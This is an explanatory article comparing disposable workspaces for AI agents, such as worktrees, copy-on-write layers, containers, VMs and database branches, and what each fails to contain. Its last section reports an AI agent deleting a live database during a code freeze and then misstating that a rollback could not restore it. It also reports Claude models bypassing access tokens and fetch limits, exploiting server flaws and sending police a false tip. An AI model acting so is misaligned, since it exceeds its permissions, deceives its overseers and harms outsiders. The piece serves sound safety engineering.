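# Disposable workspaces for AI agents: copies, branches and containers, and whether they raise task completion

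## What a disposable workspace is

A disposable workspace is a separate copy of some files, a database or a whole machine that an AI agent can work in and people can delete without affecting the original. The original is what people rely on and ultimately want the task to change, such as a team's project folder or a shop's database. When the agent stops, someone reviews the changes and either applies them to the original or deletes the copy. Common forms are a second folder of project files, a container (a set of files and programs that runs apart from the rest of the machine) and a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

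Advocates claim that these workspaces reduce the damage from an agent's mistakes and help agents finish more of their tasks. Either claim could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### What an agent can change

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a command line, and reading the results. The model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, runs the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again, until the model replies without a tool call. One instruction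 from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The user usually wanted the code that the agent wrote or edited on the machine, so the closing message is often a formality.

An invented example shows how far the changes can spread. A company asks an agent to upgrade the library that handles payments in its web shop, and to migrate one database table, which means changing the table's columns and rewriting its rows to fit. The project has 2 GB of files, 5 GB of installed packages (other people's code that the shop needs in order to run) and a 40 GB database. To do this job the agent may change six kinds of state:

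- **Project files.** The agent edits the code that calls the payment library.
- **Version history.** The team uses Git, which records every saved version of the project in a hidden folder called `.git`. The agent can add versions or rewrite old ones. The same folder holds hooks, scripts that Git runs on events such as saving a version. Docker's *Isolation layers*, a documentation page from the container company, warns that an altered hook does not appear in Git's ordinary list of differences.
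- **Installed packages.** The upgrade replaces the payment library and probably several packages that it depends on.
- **Running processes.** A test server keeps the old library in memory until somebody restarts it.
- **Databases.** The migration rewrites rows that may exist nowhere else.
- **Outside services.** A test of the new library may contact the payment provider, and a careless test may charge a real card.

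The main distinction in *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for saving and restoring what agents change, is between local and remote state. Local state is the files and processes on the agent's machine. Remote state is held by somebody else's service, and the agent can see and change it only through that service's interface. A charged card or a sent email is an outside effect, which is a change beyond the workspace that deleting the workspace does not undo.

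These kinds of state depend on each other, so a copy or an undo function that covers only some of them can leave them inconsistent. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives the example of files and process memory, where restoring only one leaves running programs with files that don't match their memory. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans up database records and writes a local report. Reverting only the report leaves it inconsistent with the database. The rewind command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also covers only some changes. It reverses edits made with the agent's file-editing tools, but not changes that a shell command made to files. In the web shop, such a rewind could bring back the old payment code but leave the new library installed.

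### Create, work, inspect, keep or discard

People use a disposable workspace in four steps, which Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* describes for code. The user starts a virtual machine in what Docker calls clone mode, which makes a private copy of the Git project inside the machine. The agent creates a branch (a named line of versions) and edits there. The user then fetches that branch and compares it with the main version. If the work is good, the user merges it into the project; if not, the user deletes the virtual machine and everything in it.

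The inspector can be a person or a program. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes a file system for agents in which a copy can be merged into the original as soon as its tests pass. A program that decides whether the final state completes the task is called a verifier. The fourth step is only as reliable as the verifier or person inspecting the result.

Keeping the result is simple for code but much harder for the web shop's database, because customers keep placing orders while the agent works. Replacing the original 40 GB database with the agent's migrated copy would erase every order placed since the copy was made. The team therefore wants to keep the migration script, which it can run again on the original. Wang and Zheng avoid the conflict by making the original read-only while copies of it exist. This works for a code folder, but it would prevent the shop from taking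 orders.

### A copy is one thing, confinement another

Confinement means limiting what an agent's commands may read, write or contact, whether or not the agent works on a copy. Product pages tend to use "sandbox" for confinement, for copies and for both together, which causes a lot of confusion.

*One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) describes two ways to handle operations that would change the system, so that people can try untrusted software safely. The operating system can restrict an operation, which means it either refuses it or reports success without doing anything. It can also redirect the operation to a private copy, and send all later reads of the same file to that copy. Restriction is easy to build, but it breaks programs that write a file and then read it back, because they find the old contents or nothing. Sun and colleagues therefore made restriction their last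 resort.

Current products offer confinement without a disposable workspace, and the reverse. Whichever workspace the user picks, Docker confines the agent in a virtual machine with a separate operating system and a proxy that allows connections only to permitted destinations. But in direct-mount mode the agent edits the user's real project folder, and Docker says there is "no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem". Similarly, Anthropic's confined command line for Claude Code by default lets commands write only to the current project folder and its subfolders. In either setting, an agent could delete the payment code in the original project without breaking a rule.

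A Git worktree is a second folder of checked-out files that shares the project's history with the main folder. Anthropic's guide to running Claude Code in worktrees lists several checks meant to stop the agent from editing the main folder, including checks on the path of each edit and the text of each Git command. None of them tracks which files a shell command writes, so a copy command aimed at the main folder gets past them. Both folders also share the same `.git` folder, and a worktree doesn't restrict network access.

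| | No confinement | Confinement |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works on the original** | An ordinary session in the project folder. Edits take effect at once, and commands reach whatever the user can reach. | Docker's direct mount. Edits still take effect at once, but commands cannot reach other folders or forbidden network addresses. |
| **Agent works on a copy** | A Git worktree. Edits land in separate files, but commands can still write elsewhere and use the network. | Docker's clone mode. Edits stay in a private copy, and the network proxy limits connections. |

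Even the arrangement in the bottom right cell gives incomplete protection. Clone mode stops the agent from changing the user's project, but the agent can still read all of it, including password and key files that Git does not track. Anthropic points out that any arrangement with network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

Different kinds of state in one session can fall in different cells of the table. If the web shop's agent works in a worktree, the new folder contains only the files that Git tracks, so at most 2 GB of the 47 GB are copied. The packages are missing, and somebody has to install them again. The settings file with the database address is probably missing too, because teams usually keep such files out of Git. Claude Code can copy that file over automatically. The program then runs, but it connects to the original database, so the agent migrates the real database table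 while editing only a copy of the code.

### Older systems

Databases have had the keep-or-discard step for decades. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a group of actions that either commits, so that all its effects last, or aborts, so that none do. Gray traced the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate and then bind themselves by signing. For the practice of leaving old records intact, Gray cited bookkeeping, where accountants correct an error by adding a new entry and never alter the old one. Early computers also kept the old records, since each run read the old master tape and the day's activity and wrote a new master tape. Disks made it possible to change data in place, and most systems began doing so for speed.

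Gray also sorted actions by whether they can be undone. Work on temporary files needs no undoing. The system can and must undo ordinary database writes if the transaction aborts. Nobody can undo what Gray calls "real" actions, such as dispensing cash. Once a transaction has committed, the only remedy is another transaction that compensates for it, such as a second payment to an employee who was underpaid. The agent that charges a real card in a test has taken a real action in Gray's sense, and a refund compensates for it.

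Copying 47 GB for every task would be slow. File systems can avoid this with copy-on-write, in which a copy and its original share all unchanged data and the disk stores only the changes separately. *File System Design for an NFS File Server Appliance* (Hitz, Lau and Malcolm, 1994) describes a file server that uses this technique to take snapshots, which are saved states that people can go back to. The server arranges everything on disk as a tree of blocks, and a new snapshot copies only the root. When a user later changes a block, the server writes the new version elsewhere and points the live tree at it, while the snapshot still points at the old block. A week of snapshots typically took up 10 to 20 percent of the disk. Hitz and colleagues credit databases with using the technique earlier. The snapshots were read-only, so users could restore lost files from them but could not work in them.

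In 2003, *Isolated Program Execution*, by Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, presented Alcatraz, a Linux tool that intercepted an untrusted program's changes to files and put them in a hidden store. The changes were visible to the program but not to the rest of the system. When the program finished, the user got a summary of the modified files, could open them, and then committed or discarded all the changes. Two years later, Sun and colleagues moved the mechanism into the operating system and extended copy-on-write from single files to whole directory trees. They reported slowdowns typically below 10 percent, whereas Alcatraz could more than double a program's running time.

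That is already the four-step cycle, with an untrusted program in place of the agent. Sun and colleagues wanted helper programs that would hold back network messages until the user committed, but had built one only for files. Two decades later, discarding a copy in Wang and Zheng's prototype still does not reverse anything the agent did over the network, which they leave to future work. They add support for many copies at once, where the changes from the first successful copy go into the original and the other copies become invalid.

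### Less damage, more completed tasks

A disposable workspace limits damage almost by definition, for whatever the copy covers. If people can delete the workspace and leave the original unchanged, the only loss from a mistake inside it is the work done there. It doesn't protect against effects outside the workspace, damage to state that nobody copied, or a bad change that the inspector lets through.

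It is less obvious that a copy would raise the completion rate, the share of attempts whose final state passes the task's check. Sun and colleagues required programs to behave identically inside and outside the workspace. If a copy meets that standard, an agent that issues the same commands in it gets the same results. On an imperfect copy, the agent may do worse. A fresh worktree lacks the installed packages, and Docker notes that if a user gives a virtual machine only a worktree made outside it, the agent there cannot use Git. Any gain therefore has to come from something the copy makes possible, and there are three plausible routes.

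Disposable workspaces can reduce interruptions and blocked actions. Many harnesses require the user's approval before a risky command, but a user who knows that a database table is a copy can let the agent delete it without asking. Anthropic argues that constant requests slow the work, and that people who approve all day stop reading what they approve. It makes this argument for confinement, though, which also blocks some actions. The same Anthropic guide lists common developer tools that don't run under confinement. An approval request lowers the completion rate only when the user refuses something the task needs or nobody answers before time runs out.

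**The ability to undo.** Suppose the agent drops a column halfway through the migration and then finds that it needed the contents. With a snapshot from before the mistake, it can roll back (restore the workspace to that earlier state) and continue. Without one, as Guo and colleagues observe, the agent must rebuild the old state through extra tool calls, which is impossible if the data is gone.

Disposable workspaces let agents make several attempts at once. Three agents could try three ways of upgrading the payment library, each in its own copy, and the team could keep whichever passes the tests. In one shared folder, they would overwrite each other's files. This is the most plausible way for workspaces to raise task completion, but also the easiest to misread, because three attempts use the model about three times as much, and any gain could come from the extra use. The fair comparison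 is with independent retries, which run one after another for the same money, each from the task's starting state with nothing carried over. Those also need a clean starting state, but only one workspace at a time. Three full copies of the web shop would fill 141 GB, including 120 GB for the database.

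## Choosing how to make the copy

Methods for copying a workspace range from a Git branch, which duplicates nothing at first, to a snapshot of a whole running machine. Each method copies only some of the state that a task may change, and the agent works directly on the original for the rest, so the choice of method depends first on what the task will change.

Copying speed matters less often than the research papers suggest. According to Wang and Zheng, one call to a language model takes 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds, so a team that makes one workspace per task will hardly notice whether the copy took 1 millisecond or 500. Speed matters more for an agent that saves its state after every step and often returns to earlier steps. In the *DeltaBox* tests of such agents, saving and restoring with existing tools took 39 to 51 percent of the total running time.

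### Git branches and worktrees

Creating a Git branch copies no files, because a branch is only a name for a line of versions. The project folder shows one branch at a time. GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?* describes a developer who has to fix an urgent bug halfway through other work. The developer sets the unfinished edits aside, switches to the main branch, creates a new branch, makes the fix, switches back and restores the edits, often reinstalling packages along the way. An agent on a branch works under the same conditions, in the user's own folder. Deleting the branch removes the versions that exist only there and leaves the main version unchanged. A branch doesn't protect unsaved edits, installed packages or files that Git doesn't track, but it is good enough for one agent making a small code change while nobody else uses the folder.

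A worktree gives the agent a second folder and its own branch. According to the Git manual, the new folder shares everything with the original repository, including branch names, except for a few files such as `HEAD`, which records the version the folder currently shows. An agent that deletes a branch in one worktree therefore deletes it for every folder. However, Git refuses to open the same branch in two worktrees at once.

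Deleting a worktree destroys the packages installed in it and any edits the agent hasn't committed. Committed work stays in the shared history, so an agent that commits often loses little. Worktrees have existed since 2015, and GitHub's Copilot app now creates a new one for each session by default. GitHub also warns that every worktree needs its own packages, which for the web shop means another 5 GB each.

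### A plain copy of the folder

An ordinary recursive copy duplicates everything in the project folder, including the packages, the `.git` folder and any password files. For the web shop that is 7 GB. The agent can start work at once, and it can't damage the original's history or hooks, because the copy has its own. But larger folders take longer to copy. *DeltaBox* gives 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds for a copy, against 100 milliseconds to 1 second for a worktree.

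When somebody deletes a plain copy, they also lose the versions the agent saved in it, unless the team fetched them first. In Python projects, the package folder often contains scripts that include the full path of the original folder, so an install command run in the copy can change the original's packages. Still, for a small project, a plain copy is the method that requires the least learning.

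### Copy-on-write layers

A copy-on-write layer gives the agent what looks like a full copy of the folder. The original folder is a read-only base, all writes go to an initially empty layer on top, and the agent sees the two as one merged folder. Linux includes such a system, OverlayFS. AgentFS, a tool from the database company Turso, does the same for agents, and Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes its rules.

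Suppose the web shop's agent reads `cart.js`, edits `payment.js` and deletes `old_gateway.js`.

1. To read `cart.js`, the system looks in the top layer first. The file isn't there, so the system reads it from the base and copies nothing.
2. When the agent edits `payment.js`, the system copies the whole file into the top layer and changes that copy. Every later read of `payment.js` finds the new version first. The base still holds the old one.
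3. The system can't remove `old_gateway.js` from a read-only base. If it did nothing, the next lookup would fall through the top layer and find the file again. It therefore writes a marker for that name in the top layer, and any lookup that meets the marker reports that the file doesn't exist.

The marker is called a whiteout in Turso and Linux, and Wang and Zheng call it a tombstone. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a Linux whiteout is either a device file with the number 0/0 or an empty file with a special attribute. When the agent lists a folder that exists in both layers, the system combines the two lists of names, according to the same documentation.

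The top layer now contains one edited file and one marker, which together give a reviewer the complete list of changes. To discard the work, the user deletes the layer, which AgentFS keeps in a single database file. The original needs no repair because nothing wrote to it. Keeping the work takes more effort. BranchFS, Wang and Zheng's file system, applies the deletions to the original and then copies the changed files over. OverlayFS has no command for this, and Turso tells users to apply the changes by hand or with a script.

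The savings depend on the size of the files that change, because the first write to a file copies the whole file. Turso says that a 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes takes up about 1 MB in the layer, but that holds only if the changed files are small. If a 40 GB database sits in one file, changing a single row copies all 40 GB. Some file systems share data in small blocks instead. DeltaBox uses one that copies only the 4 KB blocks that an edit overwrites.

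The base also has to stay unchanged while the agent is working. If a colleague edits `cart.js` in the original, the agent sees the new version, because it reads that file from the base. But it won't see a colleague's edits to `payment.js`, because it has its own copy of that file. The agent can end up with a mixture of files that nobody has tested together. Wang and Zheng adopted their read-only rule to avoid merge conflicts, but it also prevents this problem.

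BranchFS has the clearest speed measurements for this method. Creating a layer means making one new directory, so the size of the base folder shouldn't affect creation time. Wang and Zheng measured 292 microseconds for a folder of 100 files, 317 for 1,000 and 310 for 10,000. They didn't test larger folders. Keeping a 1 KB change took 317 microseconds, a 100 KB change 514 microseconds and a 1 MB change 2.1 milliseconds, so the promise of "under 1 ms" holds only for small changes. Discarding took between 0.3 and 0.9 milliseconds. These are medians of ten runs on a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory, and the creation times exclude launching the command-line tool.

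Reading through the BranchFS layer does slow reads down. Ordinary reads ran at 1,655 MB per second, compared with 8,800 without BranchFS. A mode that reads unchanged files directly reached 7,236. The test read a single 50 MB file from start to end, so it is weak evidence of how a build that opens thousands of small package files would perform.

BranchFS also has a safety gap with symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. If a link gives the full path of something outside the workspace, BranchFS follows it to the real file, so an agent that edits through the link may change the original.

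Both OverlayFS and Btrfs, another Linux file system with copy-on-write, normally require administrator rights, which developers and their agents may not have. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox that works without these rights. When a confined program tries to write a file, the Linux kernel pauses the request and passes it to a supervisor program, which redirects the write to a separate directory. At the end, the user can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. Starting a trivial command this way took about 6 milliseconds, of which Sandlock added about 5.

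Sandlock's best-known figure, about 1,900 forks a second, measures how fast it copies processes rather than workspaces. A fork is a duplicate of a running process that shares the parent's memory until one of them changes it. A program can load its data once, for example, and then fork a thousand workers that all start with the data in memory. Wang and Zheng timed 1,000 forks at about 530 milliseconds, on the same model of processor as in the BranchFS tests. The workers don't yet get separate layers for their files, which Wang and Zheng name as a next step. Forking therefore suits short calculations that return a result, but agents that edit the same project need the file layers.

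### Containers and virtual machines

Agents that each have their own layer over the project folder still share the rest of the machine. Two agents that each start a test server will compete for the same network port, and if one agent upgrades a system library, the library changes for the other too. An agent in its own container has separate system files, installed programs and network ports, but still uses the host machine's operating system kernel (the core, which controls memory and devices). The container starts from an image, a stored set of files that many containers can share, and writes its changes to a private layer. Deleting the container deletes that layer and stops its programs. Changes to any folder that the user mounted from the host remain, because the container works on the original folder.

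Starting a container is slower than starting an ordinary process, but the delay rarely matters. In the Wang and Zheng tests, Docker took roughly a quarter of a second to run a trivial command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The team also has to build the image, but it can include the web shop's 5 GB of packages once and reuse them for every agent.

Saving a container partway through a task works less well. Docker's commit command turns the container's current files into a new image. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, notes that this keeps edited code, installed packages and configuration files but loses running services, background jobs and the state of the terminal. It can also be slow. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that saving 2 GB with containers took 11.21 seconds. The team's own tool, Checkpoint-lite, took 66 milliseconds to save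 the files alone, regardless of how many there were, because it shares unchanged data. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

DAPLab concludes that containers are the wrong tool for agents that explore. That is reasonable for an agent that needs to return to the middle of a task, but many agents run once from a clean start to finish, and the missing terminal state doesn't affect them.

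A virtual machine also has its own kernel, so it shares only the physical hardware, any folders the user mounted and outside services with other workspaces. Deleting the machine removes everything inside it. The extra separation matters mainly for confinement. Even Wang and Zheng, who built a lighter alternative, recommend small virtual machines where hostile users share a computer. A virtual machine also suits a task that changes the operating system itself, such as a kernel upgrade.

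Virtual machine snapshots can include memory as well as files, but they also include a lot of data that the task never touched. *DeltaBox* reports measurements of two virtual-machine sandboxes for agents. E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.42 seconds to restore it, and CubeSandbox took 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. Copying files took at most 11 percent of the time in any of these operations. CubeSandbox spent most of its save time on memory, and E2B spent the largest part of its restore time waiting for the restored agent to respond.

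Some virtual-machine software saves the memory and the disk separately. A snapshot from Firecracker, a widely used program for running small virtual machines, contains the memory but not the disk. The user has to save the disk at the same moment by other means, or the two won't match.

### Snapshots of running processes

DAPLab describes an agent that has installed a web application, started its servers, logged in to a test service and reproduced a bug in a browser. The agent has three fixes to try from this point. If it tried each one in a fresh container, it would have to repeat all that work three times. A snapshot of the running processes would let each attempt begin with the servers running and the bug already reproduced.

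Programs that save and restore running processes have existed for years. CRIU, the standard one on Linux, writes a process's memory and its list of open files to disk and rebuilds the process later. DAPLab found the terminal harder to restore than it had expected. An agent's commands often depend on earlier ones, which may have changed the current folder, set a variable or activated a set of packages. The shell (the program that reads those commands) keeps track of these changes and needs a working terminal device, so restoring the shell alone isn't enough. DAPLab's tool Waypoint saves the terminal session along with the files and processes. The lab also released StateFork, a common set of commands for creating, saving and restoring workspaces. It lets the same agent run on Docker, Firecracker, CRIU or Waypoint without changes, which makes it easier to compare them fairly.

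DeltaBox starts from the observation that little changes between one step and the next. In recorded runs of a coding agent, a step changed on average 12.2 percent of the process memory and about 0.005 percent of the files. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes, in the time while the agent waits for the model's reply:

1. It makes the current top layer of the file system read-only and puts an empty layer above it. OverlayFS can't normally do this while programs have files open, so the developers modified it.
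2. It forks the agent's process and freezes the duplicate, which serves as a template for that moment.
3. In the background, CRIU writes the changed memory to disk, in case DeltaBox later has to drop the template to free memory.

To return to a snapshot, DeltaBox switches to the old stack of layers and forks the frozen template. The new process continues from the instruction after the snapshot.

*DeltaBox* reports speed figures from different tests, which are easy to mix up. In one test, a single template produced up to 64 copies at once, and each copy took 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds, measured across nine recorded runs on bug-fixing tasks. In another, the system had to return to one earlier state. DeltaBox took 1.86 milliseconds on average, while the slowest competitor took 14.2 seconds, about 7,600 times as long. That competitor copied the folder afresh, restarted the agent and repeated all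 the recorded commands. Copying files took only 4 percent of its time.

Even that ratio overstates DeltaBox's advantage, because few people who need frequent snapshots would choose to repeat every command. A plain combination of CRIU and file snapshots restored the same states in 0.61 seconds, and E2B did it in 0.42 seconds. In another test, each system made up to 64 complete copies of a process holding 64 MB in memory, and each copy checked its contents. DeltaBox was 10 to 25 times as fast as the two virtual-machine sandboxes. All the tests ran on a 96-core server, with 8 GB of memory for the DeltaBox machine.

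DeltaBox's copies are fast but isolate less, because they run inside one virtual machine and share its kernel, its network connection and every file outside the task's own code folder. The fast method also works only if the agent's process has a single thread when it is saved. Otherwise DeltaBox restores from the CRIU file, a slower method that averaged 9.29 milliseconds in a test. Frozen templates also use memory, and without limits, total memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 snapshots.

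Ang and colleagues explain why even a perfect process snapshot can go wrong. In their example, a Python process has an open connection to a database and has already read the list of its tables. If the agent branches only the process, both copies write to the same database. If it branches only the database, Python still has the old list of tables in memory. The snapshot therefore has to cover everything the process depends on, which here includes the database.

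### Database branches

A database branch is a separate, writable version of a database that shares unchanged data with its parent. Agents seem to use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Neon, a hosted database service, agents created 20 times more branches than people and performed 50 times more rollbacks. The paper doesn't give the period, the number of users or whether the comparison is per user. Heavy use also doesn't show that the agents did better work.

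Ordinary transactions let a program try changes and undo them, but they suit an agent poorly. Other connections can't see uncommitted changes, so the web shop's test server would still read the old table until the agent committed its migration. An agent also can't leave one version half-finished, try another on the same connection and then return to the first.

Database makers have built branches in several ways:

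- PostgreSQL 18, the current generation of a popular free database in these tests, can clone a database by having the file system share its blocks. This needs a suitable file system, and nobody may be connected to the source database while the clone is made.
- Neon keeps a log of every change. A new branch marks a point in that log and records its own changes from there. When the agent reads data, Neon rebuilds the relevant page from the log if it has no ready copy. Each active branch also gets its own server.
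- Dolt stores the data as a tree in which a hash, a short code calculated from the contents, identifies each block. A new branch is just a pointer to the top of the tree. An update copies only the blocks on the path to the changed rows, which also makes it quick to list the differences between two branches.

Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, tested six such options on five workloads that imitate agents. In the software development workload, for example, five workers each take 20 steps, and in each step a worker creates a branch, changes the tables and data, and runs queries to check the result. Each workload had two hours. No database completed all five. Neon and Dolt were the strongest overall:

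| Workload | Steps | Completed on Neon | Completed on Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | all |
| Finding the change that caused a failure | 10 | all | all |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | all |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | no final count |

Neon's hosted service allowed only 20 active branches at a time, so later steps that needed more failed. Dolt had no such limit, but its reads slowed as the number of branches and changes grew. In a smaller version of the test that both could finish, Dolt's reads took up to 4,000 times as long as Neon's, while Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Network delay explains part of Neon's slower branching, since Neon ran as a cloud service and Dolt ran on the researchers' own machine.

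The other options did worse, partly for reasons unrelated to their design. Xata's staff switched off the researchers' access during the tests, and Tiger Data's service limited their request rate. PostgreSQL's clones and transactions handled only the two workloads that discard each branch immediately. None of the six could run one query across several branches, so an agent comparing 1,000 simulated outcomes has to query each branch and combine the answers itself.

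Most teams won't reach the scale at which these failures occur. Three agents on the web shop need three branches, well below Neon's limit. Ang and colleagues also found that idle branches didn't slow down reads on another branch in either database. The failures are an obstacle for an agent that searches through hundreds of database states. For a handful of agents, practical considerations matter more in choosing a database, such as whether the team already uses it.

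### Matching the method to the task

The table assumes that the user has mounted no folders from the original, since a mounted folder stays shared whatever the method.

| Method | What it duplicates | What stays shared | What deletion destroys | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git branch | Nothing at first, then each saved version | The project folder and everything else on the machine | Versions saved only on that branch | One agent makes a small code change and nobody else uses the folder |
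| Worktree | Files that Git tracks | Git history, databases, system programs | Unsaved edits and packages installed there | Several agents edit code and their tests need no database |
| Plain folder copy | The whole folder, with packages and private files | Everything outside the folder | All work in the copy, with its Git history | The folder is small |
| Copy-on-write layer | Files that the agent changes | Unchanged files, processes, databases | All changes in the layer | The folder is large, or the agent needs many copies |
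| Container | Changes to system files and programs | The kernel and the stored image | Its files and running programs | Agents need different packages or run their own servers |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system | Physical hardware | Everything inside it | The code may be hostile, or the task changes the system itself |
| Process snapshot | Changed memory, usually with changed files | Whatever the tool leaves out, often the kernel | The saved point in the task | The agent keeps returning to a state that took long to reach |
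| Database branch | Changed rows or blocks | Unchanged data and sometimes the server | Changes to rows and tables | The task writes to a database |

Most real tasks need more than one row of the table. Suppose the web shop's team asks two agents to try different payment libraries and gives each a worktree. The code is separate, but Claude Code has copied the same settings file into both folders, so both agents connect to the same database. The first agent renames a column in the payments table. The second agent's tests still use the old name, so they fail, and the agent starts to "repair" correct code. Tests can also pass only because the other agent has already added a column they need. In either case, the team can't tell from the test results which library works.

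Each agent therefore also needs its own database branch. If the shop runs on ordinary PostgreSQL, the team can't clone the live database without disconnecting customers. It can instead restore last night's backup to a second database and clone that for each agent. The full 40 GB is stored only once because the clones share their unchanged blocks. The agents' data is a day old.

A copy-on-write layer would suit this team's code better than a worktree. The layer covers the whole 7 GB folder, so the packages are already there, and each agent stores only the files it changes. Both agents also start test servers, so the team should run each agent in its own container, with the layer as its project folder. The task doesn't require a virtual machine for copying, and a process snapshot would help only if the agents kept returning to a running server.

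The team still has to put the address of the right database clone into each agent's settings file. That edit is saved in the agent's layer and doesn't change the original file. But if the team later keeps the whole layer, it keeps that edit too, and the live shop will connect to the agent's test database. The team therefore has to exclude the settings file from whatever it keeps. The file probably also contains the key for the payment provider, which both agents can use to charge real cards even if the team has copied everything else correctly.

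## Limiting effects that cannot be discarded

Suppose one of the web shop's agents tests the new payment library with the live key and charges a customer's card $80. If the team then deletes the agent's container, file layer and database clone, the charge remains because it is recorded on the payment provider's computers.

Discarding the workspace cannot recall an email the agent has sent, because the recipient's mail server has its own copy. It also cannot undo damage to the shop's live database if the agent connected to it with a password from the copied settings file.

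### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible effects

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, divides the effects of tool calls into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. A reversible effect, such as a changed setting, can be undone completely. A compensatable effect calls for a second action such as a refund, the remedy that Gray described for committed transactions. An irreversible effect has no such remedy, as when the agent emails the shop's customer list to a stranger.

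How reversible an action is depends partly on the circumstances. A deleted database table can be fully restored from a current backup, but is lost if there is no backup. If the only backup of an orders table is from last night, the team can recover everything except today's orders. An email can be cancelled while it is still in the outbox.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, and its model Claude classified about 8,000 of them as irreversible based on context such as the preceding conversation.

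The figure is rough. Claude often couldn't tell a real action from one in a test or simulation, so some of those 8,000 calls may have had no effect on anyone. But nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where an agent makes many small edits that are easy to undo, and the share could well be higher in customer service or finance. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where possible, but privacy rules kept its staff from reading customers' data. The sample also covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

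The 0.8 percent figure is the share of tool calls that were irreversible, not the share of tasks that included one. At that rate, a task with 100 calls would contain 0.8 irreversible actions on average. These actions probably cluster, with several in a task that involves answering customers and none in most coding tasks, but Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sessions to check.

### The Replit database

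In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a company that provides a service for writing and hosting programs. Lemkin reported on X that the agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent said a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

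That separation is a disposable workspace for the database. It would have prevented the loss, because the agent would have deleted a development copy instead of the live records. Copying only the code would not have helped, because the deletion went through a database connection. Nor would a database copy have helped if the agent's settings still contained the live address and password. The code freeze gave no protection because it was only an instruction to the model, and no program enforced it.

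A copy also wouldn't have corrected the false statement about the rollback, and that statement could have led Lemkin to give up on data that still existed. The deletion could be reversed only because an earlier state of the database was available. In a busy shop, the same rollback would have erased every order placed after that state was recorded.

### Forms on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites and servers. In some cases a model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a fee or an access token to reach data. In others it submitted sensitive forms, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

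The best-documented case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled somebody "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

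The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The website's spam filter, rather than anything on Anthropic's side, had limited the harm.

A copy of the agent's machine would have prevented none of these cases. The tip reaches the same police server whether the agent works on the original machine or in a virtual machine deleted a minute later. A copy of the website, with saved pages and a form that sends nothing, could have helped, but it changes the test. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that some of the evaluations had internet access on purpose, so that Anthropic could grade Claude on real-world tasks.

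Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Rijo points out that the company didn't say how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs, so the report can't show how often an agent does such things. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.

### Live credentials and test accounts

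The simplest safeguard is to keep live credentials out of the workspace. The web shop's team already has to edit each agent's settings file to add the clone's address, so it can remove the live payment key at the same time. A command to delete every table then reaches only the clone, whatever led the agent to issue it.

Finding all the credentials is difficult. A password may also be in an old version in the Git history, in a variable that the shell passes to every program, or in a login token that a command-line tool stored months ago. The protection ends when the team keeps the agent's code, which then runs with the live key. Some outside effects need no credentials, such as submitting a public tip form.

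Test accounts let the agent use an outside service without real consequences. Stripe, a payment provider, issues test keys that work with invented card numbers and move no money. The shop's agent can make a thousand test payments, including ones that Stripe is supposed to decline. But a test account contains none of the shop's real customers or saved cards, so a payment upgrade can pass there and still fail on an old subscription. Many services offer no test account, and the team then has to write a stand-in program that imitates the service's replies. Tests against that program are reliable only to the extent that its replies match the real ones.

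### Limiting network destinations

An allowlist names the network destinations an agent may contact, and a program such as Docker's proxy blocks the rest. The web shop's agents need the package registry and the payment provider, and probably little else. With such a list, an agent can't submit a form to a police department.

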